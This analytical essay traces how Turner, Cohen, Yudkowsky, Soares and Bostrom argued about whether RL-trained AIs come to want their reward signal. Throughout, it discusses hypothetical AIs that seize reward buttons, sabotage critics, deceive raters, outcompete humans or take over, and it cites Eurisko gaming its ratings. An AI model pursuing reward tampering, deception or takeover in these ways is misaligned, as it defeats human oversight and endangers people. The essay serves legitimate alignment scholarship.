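6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win. Here the weaker one is humanity.

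From the test with the paper, the agent learns that its reward depends on what is in front of the camera. It then has a reason to keep a 1 there and to stop anyone from removing it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none to grow food.

The mathematics is about an ideal agent, but Cohen and Hutter used it to make a forecast. They wrote in The Decoder, a technology news site, that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". In an essay that followed the paper, Cohen estimated how often each assumption would hold for the systems people will run. Even with deliberately optimistic figures, he gave only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by developers who took no precautions would violate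 at least one assumption. This estimate contradicts Turner's prediction.

Cohen's essay also clearly states the definitional claim. If reward depends only on winning at chess, he wrote, an agent that is trying to win and doesn't care about reward could earn reward at a superhuman level. He thought it likely that an agent that had only ever seen chess boards would violate the third assumption. His forecast concerned agents that act in the wider world, where they can also learn about the physical source of the reward. He wrote this after July 2022, so it cannot show what he believed before Turner's essay.

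### Turner and Pope against Cohen

Turner and Pope object to a premise that comes before all six assumptions. The ideal agent treats reward as information about its goal and tries to achieve whatever that information indicates. A policy-gradient system has no such step, so it could correctly model that its reward depends on the camera without having the goal of fooling it.

By Cohen's account, he put a test case to his critics on Twitter. An agent plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. He asked how it could play well without working out what produces reward and then acting to get more of it. They answered that it could do what people do, which is to start with ideas about what counts as success and update them for each game. Cohen replied that when reward is the measure of success, learning what causes success is the same as learning what causes reward. He added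 that an agent that had found it useful to pursue reward in games would try the same strategy elsewhere and find that it worked there too.

The first half of Cohen's reply is convincing, but only for agents that see their reward while they act. Language models usually don't, though many see something similar, such as the results of tests on code they have just written. The second half is much weaker. Using the score in an unfamiliar game to work out its rules doesn't make someone prefer a high score to everything else. A commenter beneath the essay gave the example of a monk who can predict that a drug would feel better than meditation but refuses it because it would change what he cares about.

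Cohen answered that if an agent tries to get reward, its behaviour can be analysed as reward-seeking, whatever its deeper reasons. This fits Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which depends only on an agent's choices. But in Cohen's games the score is the task, so the example can't show what the agent would do if the score and the task differed.

They also disagreed about what to infer from people, who mostly don't pursue reward for its own sake. Cohen thinks this proves little, because people are not pure reinforcement learners. They have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that they didn't have to learn through reward. The commenter objected that Turner and Pope allow for other kinds of learning in the brain and for genetically specified reward circuits.

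Even if Cohen is right about people, his explanation doesn't help his case about language models. If people are indifferent to their reward signal because many of their motives came from elsewhere, the same could be true of a language model, which learns from trillions of words before its first reward. Cohen takes this possibility seriously. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, argues that a system trained only to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction, because no human has ever taken total control of humanity. In his essay, Cohen approved of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during RL, but he expected developers to relax it as RL became more powerful.

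Cohen also conceded that his argument applies only if the agent can test which explanation is right. An agent that knows it no longer receives rewards cannot do this, and would try to satisfy both explanations. He expected most developers to want systems that keep learning, so he did not think this would protect many of them.

### Why textbooks talk this way

Most people learn RL from textbooks and never read about AIXI. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, contains the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal.

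The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward signal can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats it this way and works out the conditions a goal must meet. The hypothesis does not predict what goals a trained network will have, so it does not bear on the definitional claim or the prediction. It does conflict with the goal-specification claim, because it encourages designers to think that writing a reward function is a way to state a goal.

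RL may have inherited this wording from control theory. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed *dynamic programming*, a method for calculating the best sequence of decisions in a problem where every outcome has a known value. RL researchers adopted his formal description of such problems, the Markov decision process. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the borrowed results and algorithms still define much of what RL researchers try to achieve. One such result is that every such problem has at least one optimal policy. In this setting, "the agent maximizes reward" describes the solution to an equation. The phrase became misleading when people applied it to a neural network that training had moved some way towards the solution.

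The other explanation is that researchers believe learners maximize reward. *Reward is enough*, a well-known paper on how intelligence might arise, supports this explanation by proposing that all the abilities of an animal or an artificial agent "subserve a singular goal" of maximizing its reward. This is a claim about how agents work, and a convention inherited from Bellman can't account for it.

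However, *Reward is enough* uses the examples of a squirrel that maximizes its food and a kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness. The reward is the acorn or the clean kitchen, so the examples leave open whether the squirrel would accept a signal in place of the acorn. A researcher could fully accept the paper and still expect a trained robot to ignore its reward button. Dewey and Cohen, by contrast, both drew conclusions about advanced AI that depend on the agent preferring the signal. Nick Bostrom drew on the same line of thought in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which reached far more readers than the technical papers.

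## What has Yudkowsky written about reward and what a trained mind wants?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about machines that cheat their own goal systems ten years before Ring and Orseau described the delusion box. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and many alignment researchers discovered the field through his essays. In December 2025, Turner used Yudkowsky as his example of prominent thinkers who had forecast disaster from reward-seeking machines. Yudkowsky's writing on the subject spans more than twenty years, and his view changed on some points.

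### The wirehead fallacy

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to design the goal system of an AI that would reliably benefit people. He traced the word *wirehead* to a Larry Niven story about people who run electrodes into their own pleasure centres, and used it for an AI that has replaced its goal with the indicator of success. The cleaning robot would be a wirehead if it kept a count of the trash in the bin and came to care about the count instead of the trash.

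Yudkowsky was answering people who thought any mind with goals must end up swapping them for pleasure. They held that pleasure is by definition part of every goal system, so that "any indicator of success is the de facto supergoal of the system". (A *supergoal* is something the system wants for its own sake.) Yudkowsky calls this the wirehead fallacy. He points out that a mind can notice success through an ordinary thought, with no built-in pleasure circuit behind it. He also argues that a mind that swapped its goal for a pleasure counter should go on to swap the counter for its belief about the counter, and so on without end. This second argument is weak, because a mind could make the first swap and then stop.

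His third and much better reply is that an AI compares possible futures by the goals it has now. If it pictures a future in which a fault has flooded it with pleasure, its reaction is "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!", because that future contains less of what it currently wants. Yudkowsky repeated the argument in a 2006 book chapter on AI risk. An AI that can edit its own source code could change its goals but need not have a motive to, just as he would not knowingly "swallow a pill that made me enjoy committing murder". Turner used the same argument in 2022 to explain why his robot leaves the button alone.

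His account of pain and pleasure also resembles Turner's pizza story, in which reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it. He describes pain in its most basic form as feedback that makes an internal "cognitive event" less likely to happen again. He notes that a feeling that follows an act can influence only later decisions. Unlike Turner, Yudkowsky grants that the anticipation of pleasure looks like an ultimate goal in people.

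Yudkowsky thought an AI could do without pain. If it got distracted while crossing a room and slipped on a banana peel, it could work out that it should give more weight to the habits that favored watching the floor and less to the ones that drew its attention away. Simpler systems could get much of the same effect from probability theory. In his example, an AI that wants to produce a loud noise watches a thunderstorm and becomes 80% confident that flashes of light cause noise. If that is right, a flash should produce a noise 95% of the time. The AI assigns a value of 100 to a noise and -1 to making a flash with its monitor. It flashes the monitor, and nothing happens.

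To update its confidence, the AI can imagine 100 equally likely cases. The theory is right in 80 of them, and 4 of those would still produce silence. The theory is wrong in the other 20, and all of those would produce silence. After one silence, the theory is right in 4 of the 24 remaining cases, or about 17%.

| Failed attempts | Confidence in the theory | Net value of another flash |
|---|---|---|
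| 0 | 80% | 74 |
| 1 | 17% | 15 |
| 2 | 1% | −0.1 |

After two failures the AI gives up. Its beliefs have changed, but its goal has not, and nothing has punished it. This design is far from RL as developers practise it, where each update changes the policy itself. The AI of 2001 is a planning system whose programmers tell it about its goal, so the text cannot count as a prediction about RL-trained systems. In a footnote, Yudkowsky leaves open whether this AI wants a high reading on its microphone or a real noise in the room. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne built their 2022 argument on a similar choice, between the number on the box and the number the camera sees.

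Two further passages deal with systems that people do train or select. One is about Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to invent and rate its own rules of thumb. One rule rose to nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. Lenat had to move the rating code to a protected area. The rule had no wishes or concept of a rating, but it spread because the ratings favoured it. This is roughly how a policy-gradient learner can pick up a cheat without wanting reward. Yudkowsky took the case as a sign of low intelligence. He thought a moderately mature AI would recognize such a change as harmful to its goals and refuse to make it.

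The other passage imagines people evolving a chess AI by copying it, mutating the copies at random and keeping the winners. Yudkowsky predicts that whatever goals the AI started with would collapse into one, "Win at chess." This would happen even to an AI that began by wanting to reproduce and played chess only as a means to that. Since reproduction is the prize for winning, he expects the AI to stop wanting the prize and want only to win, which fits Turner's prediction well. But Yudkowsky also expects selection to produce a goal that matches the test exactly, which he later denied. The passage is therefore evidence against the claim that he always thought training misses its target.

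On the grading scale set out earlier, the 2001 text implies the definitional claim. Yudkowsky says that feedback works by changing which thoughts recur, and he denies that an indicator of success automatically becomes the goal. It follows that feedback alone does not make a system want the feedback. The text contains no reward function, so it does not address the goal-specification claim. It does not address the prediction either.

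### What did the smiley-face AI want?

Bill Hibbard, whose later work on model-based utility came up in the previous section, proposed in 2001 to build machines that recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Designers would then "hard-wire the result" as the innate emotional values of more intelligent machines. People's happiness would reinforce those values positively, and their unhappiness negatively. Yudkowsky attacked this plan for a decade. His best-known objection is that the AI would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Some have read this as a story about reward-seeking and others as one about a machine that misunderstands smiles, and the grading depends on which it is.

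An early version appears in an email exchange. In a message headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (SIAI is the Singularity Institute), Hibbard (2003) quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that drugs would meet the standard, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Yudkowsky wrote that the plan would seem to work until the AI could replace people with mannequins. Hibbard answered that intelligence means using a model of the world to predict long-term effects.

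In his 2006 chapter Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If so, an AI hard-wired to that network might tile the galaxy with such pictures. He compared the problem to an old story, possibly apocryphal, in which the army trains a network to spot tanks in photographs, but it learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky was confusing reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. He also thought that anyone who could build a superintelligence could build a recognizer that avoided such mistakes. Hibbard had by then proposed a second layer, in which people's agreement would teach the machine what counts as happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might mistake tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" for human agreement.

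One way to tell what this AI wants is to look at what it builds. An AI that wanted its own reward signal would have no use for faces. Like Ring and Orseau's agent, it could set the signal to its maximum and then protect that arrangement. An AI that wanted whatever its smile recognizer accepts would make faces, and if tiny ones counted, making them tiny would be the easiest way to get a great many. Yudkowsky's AI fills the galaxy with faces, so it is pursuing a badly learned concept of smiling.

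His own later descriptions of Hibbard's plan match this. In a comment under *Magical Categories*, his 2008 essay on the dispute, he noted that Hibbard had wanted to use smiling faces to reinforce behaviour, and that a superintelligence that could tell smiles from happiness would then go on caring about smiles. In 2011 he described the plan as giving the machine a utility function of "smiles".

The 2011 phrase contradicts the goal-specification claim. In Hibbard's plan the recognizer supplies reinforcement, and Yudkowsky treats what reinforces the machine as what it values, without explaining how training would produce those values. By Turner's reasoning, an AI reinforced whenever somebody smiled might come to value telling jokes, having company, or anything else that regularly came before the smiles, whereas microscopic faces would never have appeared in its training.

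Yudkowsky has a good defence, because Hibbard was the first to treat the reward as the AI's motive. Hibbard spoke of hard-wiring values, and in his reply he described RL as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. A critic may accept an opponent's assumption to show where it leads. But neither of them asked whether the finished machine would share the objective it was trained on, so the exchange does not address the definitional claim. It does not address the prediction either, because the story's AI wants something in the world and nobody in the dispute discussed a machine that wanted the signal.

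### The argument from evolution

In the same years Yudkowsky was developing an argument for the opposite view. Two of his 2007 essays, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* and *Thou Art Godshatter*, are about natural selection. Selection favoured only passing on genes, but it produced people who want many things and rarely want to pass on their genes. People act on the tastes and feelings that used to lead to surviving children, even where those no longer have that effect.

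The essays are about humans and, read strictly, make no claims about trained machines. Yudkowsky later made the connection to machines on Arbital, a reference site he helped to start. There he used the name *optimization daemon* for an optimizer that appears inside a system because an outside process has optimized the system very hard, as evolution did with apes. Such an optimizer can have goals that differ from what the outside process selects for, which implies the definitional claim. The 2019 paper on learned optimization gave the idea its standard terms.

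During the same period he did not expect a typical dangerous AI to seek reward. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) he describes what he considers the default outcome if an AI becomes able to improve itself. Researchers with shallow insights build it, and it changes itself haphazardly, which may cause its values to drift. Once it is clever enough to improve itself without such accidents, its values freeze permanently. This account does not depend on reward or mention training by reward, so its grade is "silent".

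### *AGI Ruin*, item by item

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong in June 2022, about seven weeks before Turner's essay. It is a numbered list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. He says in the preamble that he wrote the items to contradict false things that various people believe, so different items answer different opponents. Items 16 to 24 are under the heading "Central difficulties of outer and inner alignment", and the first seven of these concern what training does to an AI's goals. They use the term *loss function*, which is the function that computes the number training pushes down. In RL, developers compute the loss from the reward.

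| Item | What Yudkowsky asserts | Goal of the AI he has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Training hard on an exact loss function does not produce an AI that pursues that function in new situations | Something other than the loss function |
| 17 | Nobody knows how to put a particular property inside a system, or how to check that it is there | Unknown, perhaps hidden |
| 18 | A high reward signal does not prove that the AI behaved well, because deceiving or replacing people also produces one | The reward signal, after "even if" |
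| 19 | Nobody knows how to make training point an AI at particular things in the world | An accidental goal, then the reward, after "if" |
| 20 | People who rate an AI's behaviour make predictable mistakes | The rewards people assign, after "If" |
| 21 | An AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment | A goal that matches the loss only in training |
| 22 | There is no simple core of alignment for training to find | Same as item 21 |

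In item 16, Yudkowsky makes the definitional claim that outer optimization "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction". His evidence is that people do not pursue reproductive fitness. He also says there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same with AI, because the first solutions that training finds will score well without sharing the objective. So item 16 also implies Turner's prediction, because if trained systems will not pursue the quantity they were trained on, they will not pursue reward.

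Items 18 and 20 describe what would happen if a system maximized reward. In item 18, an AGI that strongly optimizes the reward signal "will kill you", "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal". The condition in item 20 is "If you perfectly learn and perfectly maximize the referent of rewards" that people assign, and doing so kills those people. Neither item includes an estimate of how likely this is, which a forecast would need.

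The items make most sense as two halves of one argument. Suppose an engineer plans to make the cleaning robot safe by rewarding it for clean floors. In item 16, Yudkowsky warns that the robot may not end up wanting what the reward measures. In items 18 and 20, he argues that fixing this with better training would not make the robot safe, because a robot that really wanted the reward would rather control the person with the button than clean. The argument needs the second half even if Yudkowsky thinks no robot will ever end up wanting the reward.

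Item 19 is easier to misread as a claim that RL produces reward-seekers. Yudkowsky writes there that, insofar as current methods work at all, their "on-paper design properties" allow them only to align a system with functions of its sense data and reward. All such functions, he argues, kill everyone "if optimized-over by a sufficiently powerful intelligence", because plans such as killing everyone and having "control of your reward button forever after" score well on them. But "on-paper" describes what the methods should do in theory, and three items earlier he had denied that they do it. In item 19 he also mentions "whatever goal accidentally ends up being inner-optimized over", and he allows that such a goal might happen to concern the outside world, as human goals partly do.

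But the two-part argument leaves out a third option. The engineer could use reward to shape the robot into caring about clean floors, even if the reward never describes clean floors well and the robot doesn't care about reward. Turner's approach depends on this option. Yudkowsky does have an answer, since he writes in items 17 and 19 that nobody knows how to aim training at a chosen goal. A person can accept that claim about difficulty without any view on whether AIs will want reward.

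The list does conflict with Turner on the goal-specification claim. In items 18 to 20, Yudkowsky judges a reward signal by whether it would be safe for a powerful AI to maximize, and in item 19 he treats the reward function as what training would align an AI with if it worked properly. He makes this assumption more plainly in a comment that Turner quotes. He complains that "the loss function doesn't capture what you really want", giving the seized reward button as an example, and says that alignment would be easier if it did. He says it still would not be easy, because outer optimization does not create good inner alignment. The same comment therefore makes the definitional claim and contradicts the goal-specification claim.

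### Turner's reading

Turner went through these items in January 2023. On item 16 he objected to the evidence but did not dispute the conclusion. Yudkowsky had called evolution the only known case of an optimizing process producing general intelligence, and Turner replied that every human childhood is another one. A person's brain has a built-in reward system, and the person grows up to value things other than its signal. This has happened billions of times, and it resembles AI training more closely than evolution does, because the brain learns by gradually adjusting one system through reinforcement and prediction, while evolution adjusts genes across generations.

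Yudkowsky had foreseen part of this. In item 15 he says that humans stayed roughly in line with reproductive fitness for most of their history, even after they began farming, then broke away in a quick burst of technology that included contraception. He expects AI likewise to look aligned for a long time, then fail suddenly as its abilities grow. He predicted that some readers would reply that evolution had an "information bottleneck" that gradient descent lacks, because selection had to work through a small genome while AI training adjusts every parameter directly. He thought those readers were ignoring the only case in which an outer process had produced a general intelligence.

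The two comparisons support different views about how hard alignment is. If Turner's is better, it is evidence that a crude reward system can reliably produce creatures who care about other people. But both suggest that trained systems won't necessarily want reward, since people do not chase fitness and most do not chase their brain's reward signal above all else. Turner himself had used the example of evolution in July 2022.

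His comments on items 18 and 19 were sharper. He agreed that an AI which mainly valued its reward would be dangerous, but he denied that this was a central problem, because nobody needs a reward signal that is safe to maximize. On item 19, he wrote that Yudkowsky "does not deeply understand that reward is not the optimization target". He added that he could just as well ask how to get an agent to care about its reward, since nobody knows how to ensure that either. Yudkowsky had already made the same point about inner properties in general in item 17.

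The section that contains these items opens by mocking people who treat machine learning as a genie. They think that the loss function is basically a wish in English, and that enough computing power makes the wish come true. Turner also suspected that Yudkowsky himself held the first of these beliefs. The text is consistent with this, since the joke works whether the mistake is treating the loss as a wish or expecting the wish to be granted. Items 18 to 20 also make more sense on Turner's reading.

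Turner thinks a loss function is the wrong sort of thing to be a goal, and he illustrates this by asking what it would mean for one to be "aligned" with writing good novels. It could mean that an AI gets a low loss only when it has written a good novel, that good novels are the best answer in some mathematical idealization of the training, or that training with the function produces a model that writes good novels when asked. People want only the last of these, and a loss function could achieve it without meeting the other two descriptions. Turner concedes that making the loss resemble the goal may turn out to be the most useful thing researchers can do, but he objects that people assume this instead of testing it.

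In December 2025 he made a stronger charge, writing that prominent thinkers had in 2022 "confidently forecast RL doom on the basis of reward optimization" and seemed to assume that it would happen by the definition of RL. He said Yudkowsky's list "argued that point".

The list does not support this. If Yudkowsky had thought that RL produced reward-seekers by definition, he could not have written item 16, and the passages where reward-seeking leads to disaster are all conditional. In 2001 he had already rejected an argument "by definition" about indicators of success. Turner's point about emphasis is stronger. Three of the nine items that Yudkowsky called central are about the dangers of an AI that maximizes reward, which is a lot of space for an outcome he gives reasons not to expect. Readers could easily have concluded that this was the main danger. Turner's 2023 remarks, which were mostly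 about emphasis and about confusing loss functions with goals, describe the list better than his summary of it nearly three years later.

Here are the grades for the texts that Yudkowsky wrote before Turner's essay.

| Text | Definitional | Goal-specification | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Implied | Silent | Silent |
| Objections to Hibbard (2003–2011) | Silent | Contradicted | Silent |
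| Essays on evolution (2007) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Arbital on optimization daemons | Implied | Silent | Silent |
| *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) | Stated | Contradicted | Implied |

The "implied" grade for the prediction in *AGI Ruin* is the most open to dispute. Item 16 is about loss functions in general. It rules out an accurate match but does not discuss approximate ones, so Yudkowsky could think that an AI will miss the exact loss function and still care a good deal about something close to reward.

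### Soares in 2023 and the 2025 book

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI and later his co-author, discussed the near misses in 2023 by comparing two AIs that both tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people during training. One cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong, and once it is powerful it locks everyone in cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other never cared about happiness. It has a mixture of other desires, including for energy and memory, that happened to balance out as kind behaviour in training, and once it is powerful it uses most of the universe to satisfy them. The smiley-face AI is an example of the first kind, and humans, as Yudkowsky describes them in item 16, are an example of the second.

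Soares insisted on the difference because fixing the first AI means correcting a concept, while fixing the second means making it care about a particular concept in the first place. He thought that calling both cases "goal misgeneralization" hid this, since the apes that evolved into people who use condoms never had a concept of genetic fitness to stretch too far.

Neither of Soares's AIs wants its reward signal. He also suspects that an AI will by default end up with "a thousand shards of desire" rather than a single clean goal. The phrase echoes Yudkowsky's 2007 essay and sounds much like shard theory, Turner and Pope's view that training builds many separate motivations. Soares therefore states the definitional claim and implies the prediction. His account doesn't settle the goal-specification claim, because he writes about the concept that designers hope to transmit without saying whether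 the reward has to express it.

Soares was also answering critics of the smiley-face argument. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that simple words such as "happiness" were enough to specify an AI's values, but by 2023 language models seemed to understand such words quite well. Soares agreed that GPT-4 could explain why drugging isolated people does not count as making them happy. But he wrote that the difficulty had always been making the AI pursue the concept, and that understanding happiness well does not make a system pursue it. This is a fair description of Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin*. It fits his objections to Hibbard less well, since in 2006 Yudkowsky was asking whether the network would classify a smiley face correctly, which is a question about understanding.

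Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". The title is a general form of the definitional claim. The chapter again argues from evolution, which favoured a taste for energy-rich food but produced creatures who invented calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI to have strange, unpredictable preferences. That implies Turner's prediction, since an AI that mainly wanted reward would have an easily named preference. The book appeared three years after Turner's essay, so it cannot show what Yudkowsky or Soares believed before the essay.

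Soares's remark about the ape points to a weakness in the comparison with evolution when it is applied to reward. Early humans could not have aimed at genetic fitness because they did not know it existed, but a language model already has the concept of reward when RL begins.

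## What did Bostrom's Superintelligence say about reinforcement learning?

Yudkowsky mostly wrote about reward while arguing about something else, but Bostrom (2014) gave reinforcement learning its own section in *Superintelligence* and reached a conclusion about it. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford at the time. Chapter 12 of his book is about the *value-loading problem*, or how to give an AI the goals its makers want it to have. He goes through the candidate methods one at a time and summarizes them in a table at the end.

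Turner quotes Bostrom's table entry for RL. In it, Bostrom writes that RL methods typically involve creating "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He thinks such a system inherently tends to wirehead as it becomes more intelligent, and concludes that RL looks unpromising. The table is on page 253 of the edition Turner used and on page 207 of the 2014 hardback.

In the preface, Bostrom warns that many of his points are probably wrong and says he placed every "might" and "probably" deliberately, so it is fair to hold him to his qualifiers. The table entry is qualified with "typically", "tendency" and "looks", but some of the passages behind it have no qualifiers.

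### A goal that never changes

Bostrom gives the textbook definition of RL as a set of techniques by which agents can learn to maximize cumulative reward. He then explains that this learning often consists of building an *evaluation function*, which assigns values to situations, actions or whole policies. His example is a program that learns backgammon by improving its evaluation of board positions.

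If a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0, a position from which the program wins 60% of its games should end up with a value of about 0.6. Bostrom holds that the program learns only *instrumental* values, meaning how useful a position is for getting something else. Learning doesn't change its *final* value, which is what it wants for its own sake. Insofar as an RL agent has a final goal, he writes, "that goal remains constant: to maximize future reward". He takes reward to be special inputs that the agent receives from its environment, so he considers wireheading likely in any RL agent whose model of the world is good enough for it to recognize the option.

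Bostrom's step from "final goal" to reward is weak. The backgammon program picks the move that leads to the position with the highest value. It could be trying to win, to collect reward, or to reach highly rated positions. These three aims coincided in every training game, so the program's history doesn't favour any one of them. Bostrom's "insofar as" expresses doubt about whether such a program has a goal, but not about which goal it would have.

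The choice matters once a system can model more than backgammon. Suppose the cleaning robot has learned to rate a tidy room at 0.9 and an untidy one at 0.3. It then acquires a world model that correctly predicts that pressing the button will yield a reward of 10 and leave the room untidy.

| How the robot scores a plan | Put the trash away | Press the button |
|---|---|---|
| By its learned rating of the resulting room | 0.9 | 0.3 |
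| By the reward it predicts | 1 | 10 |

The robot has the same information in both rows. Bostrom's inference is valid if the robot plans by predicted reward. If it plans by its learned ratings, it will press the button only after it has learned to give a high rating to the room with the button pressed.

A commenter on Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* agreed that Bostrom was confused about RL but thought a related claim was sound. RL systems may plan ahead to maximize a learned estimate of value, which need not match the reward signal. Such a system might or might not try to wirehead, whereas Bostrom's assumptions make the attempt certain. The commenter added that a learned estimate can include complicated motives that are hard to write into a reward function, such as being helpful or following rules, but that people will also find it harder to work out such a system's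 goals.

### From the optimal learner to any learner

The fullest statement of the argument is in a box of formulas a few pages later. Bostrom defines an *optimal* reinforcement learner as one that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward:

value of an action = sum over possible futures of (probability of that future × total reward in it)

This is close to the formula for AIXI, except that Bostrom leaves the probabilities general, whereas Hutter derives them from program length. Bostrom's formula is a definition, not a description of anything people train.

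Bostrom stops using the word "optimal" in the paragraphs after the formula. He writes that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realize it could secure maximum reward by manipulating its reward signal. He also writes that "a reinforcement learner" has a strong incentive to stop its rewards from depending on human wishes, and that people's relationship with it is "fundamentally antagonistic". He does not qualify any of these claims by saying how the agent came to want reward.

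He makes an exception for weak agents. People can physically prevent a weak agent from tampering with its reward channel and arrange its surroundings so that it earns reward only by doing things they approve of. Since weak agents are not optimal, he is by this point talking about reinforcement learners in general, including the kind that people build.

Bostrom then extends the worry to *actor–critic* systems, in which one module chooses actions and another measures how far the behaviour falls short of some standard. He describes the actor as selecting actions to minimize the critic's disapproval, so a clever actor might modify or remove the critic, as a dictator dissolves a parliament. PPO has this structure, but its critic only helps to compute the updates, so the algorithm does not require the actor to have the motive Bostrom describes.

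An actor could still learn to sabotage its critic. If it happened to break the critic so that it always predicted a return of zero, every positive reward would count as better than expected, and the updates would strengthen whatever the actor had just done, including the sabotage. But the actor would first have to break the critic by accident, just as the robot had to press the button by accident, whereas Bostrom's actor thinks of the sabotage in advance.

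Bostrom also discusses wireheading earlier, in chapter 8, among what he calls malignant failure modes. He considers an AI whose final goal is to maximize its future reward signal, and which short-circuits its reward pathway to hold the signal at its maximum. This is one of his examples of *perverse instantiation*, which means fulfilling a goal in a way that the people who set it did not intend. Because Bostrom stipulates the AI's goal, the example does not address what goals training produces.

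### Understanding a goal and having it

Bostrom preferred alternatives to RL. One was to give an agent a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations, so that histories with signs of self-deception score badly. Dewey had called this agent an observation-utility maximizer. Bostrom thought it could avoid wireheading in principle, but writing the utility function looked forbiddingly difficult to him, so he moved on to Dewey's value learner.

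Bostrom illustrates value learning with a sealed envelope. Somebody writes down a set of values, seals the paper inside, and gives an AI the goal of realizing whatever the paper describes. The AI doesn't know at first what the values are. Suppose it gives 90% to "reduce unnecessary suffering" and 10% to "cover all lakes with plastic shopping bags", and that realizing the right one is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Acting immediately on the likelier guess is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Opening the envelope first is worth 10 minus the value lost to the delay, so the AI opens it if the delay loses less than 1.

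Bostrom saw that another form of tampering was possible here. If the goal refers to the piece of paper without fixing a time, the AI can replace the text with something easier to satisfy, such as the wish that for every integer there should be a larger one. This is wireheading without a reward signal, and it supports Ring and Orseau's lesson that the problem extends well beyond reward maximizers.

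A few pages on, Bostrom makes a point that he could have used against his own treatment of RL. He writes that a superintelligence should easily understand human intentions, and that the difficulty is getting it to care about them. Similarly, an agent could know exactly how to seize its reward signal and have no interest in doing so. In the box of formulas, Bostrom treats the agent's realization as enough to produce the behaviour, but it is enough only if the agent already wants reward.

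### Evolution and childhood

Chapter 12 also has sections on evolutionary selection and on how people acquire their values. If Bostrom thought that a selection process need not produce agents that value what they were selected for, those sections are the most likely place for him to say so.

*Superintelligence 20*, a discussion guide from an online reading group, summarizes a hopeful argument for using evolution to select digital agents with desirable values. Humans evolved to have values that humans find desirable, so the argument is that doing the same for digital agents might not be too hard. This assumes that evolution selected for reproduction but produced creatures with many other aims. Bostrom therefore had access to the fact that Turner and Yudkowsky both build on.

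But Bostrom describes a different danger, that a powerful search may find a design that satisfies the formal criteria but not what people had in mind. For example, breeders might select cleaning robots by how many pieces of trash go into the bin. One robot learns to tip the bin out and fill it again, which satisfies the criterion perfectly because the breeders wrote the wrong one. Another robot has come to like the clack of the lid, so it scores well until somebody oils the hinge, and then it loses interest in trash. Bostrom's warning is about the first robot, while Turner's essay and item 16 of *AGI Ruin* are about the second, whose goal differs from the criterion that shaped it.

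Bostrom comes closer to Turner's view in the section on human values. He calls the way humans acquire values *associative value accretion*. People start life with a few simple preferences and a disposition to acquire others from experience, and he considers building an AI that does the same. The acquired preferences are final values, so the learner's ultimate goals change as it learns, much as in Turner's pizza story.

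However, Bostrom lists the way people acquire values as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Turner counts every childhood as a case of RL, so on his view Bostrom described a reinforcement learner whose final goal changed, a page or so after claiming that such a learner's final goal always stays constant. On Bostrom's own classification, the two passages are consistent, and the discussion of people has no implications for systems trained on reward. His account of human values therefore doesn't imply the definitional claim, because that inference needs the premise that people are reinforcement learners, which he did not supply.

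### Turner's charge

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner argued that the field's founding texts contain serious errors. His first example was the table entry, which he called "nonsense". In the modern methods he considers most useful, reward sets the strength of updates, and the trained policies do tend to get more reward. But he says nobody has justified, in theory or by experiment, the further claim that this training produces "agents that maximize reward". He says RL authors use the phrase by convention.

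Turner also claimed that people had never used RL to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. The word "intentionally" is Turner's. Bostrom wrote only "seeks", which can describe behaviour without implying intent. But the addition is fair, since Bostrom's argument depends on the stronger reading. A system that merely tends to score well gives no reason to expect wireheading.

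Turner's most damaging charge is that Bostrom judged RL unpromising, but it went on to provide "humanity's current best tools for aligning AI systems today". His example is GPT-4, which OpenAI fine-tuned with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), where the reward is based on people's comparisons of answers. Turner writes that Bostrom "perfectly anti-predicts" which techniques would work.

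This overstates what Bostrom predicted. He was asking how to load values into a system that would become superintelligent, and he called the reward-maximizing design unsuitable "in the present context". He expected RL to be manageable in weak agents, and GPT-4 is weak by his standard. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, likewise argued in a later review of Turner's essay that the success of RLHF was irrelevant, since everyone expected RL to be useful while systems were too weak to fail catastrophically.

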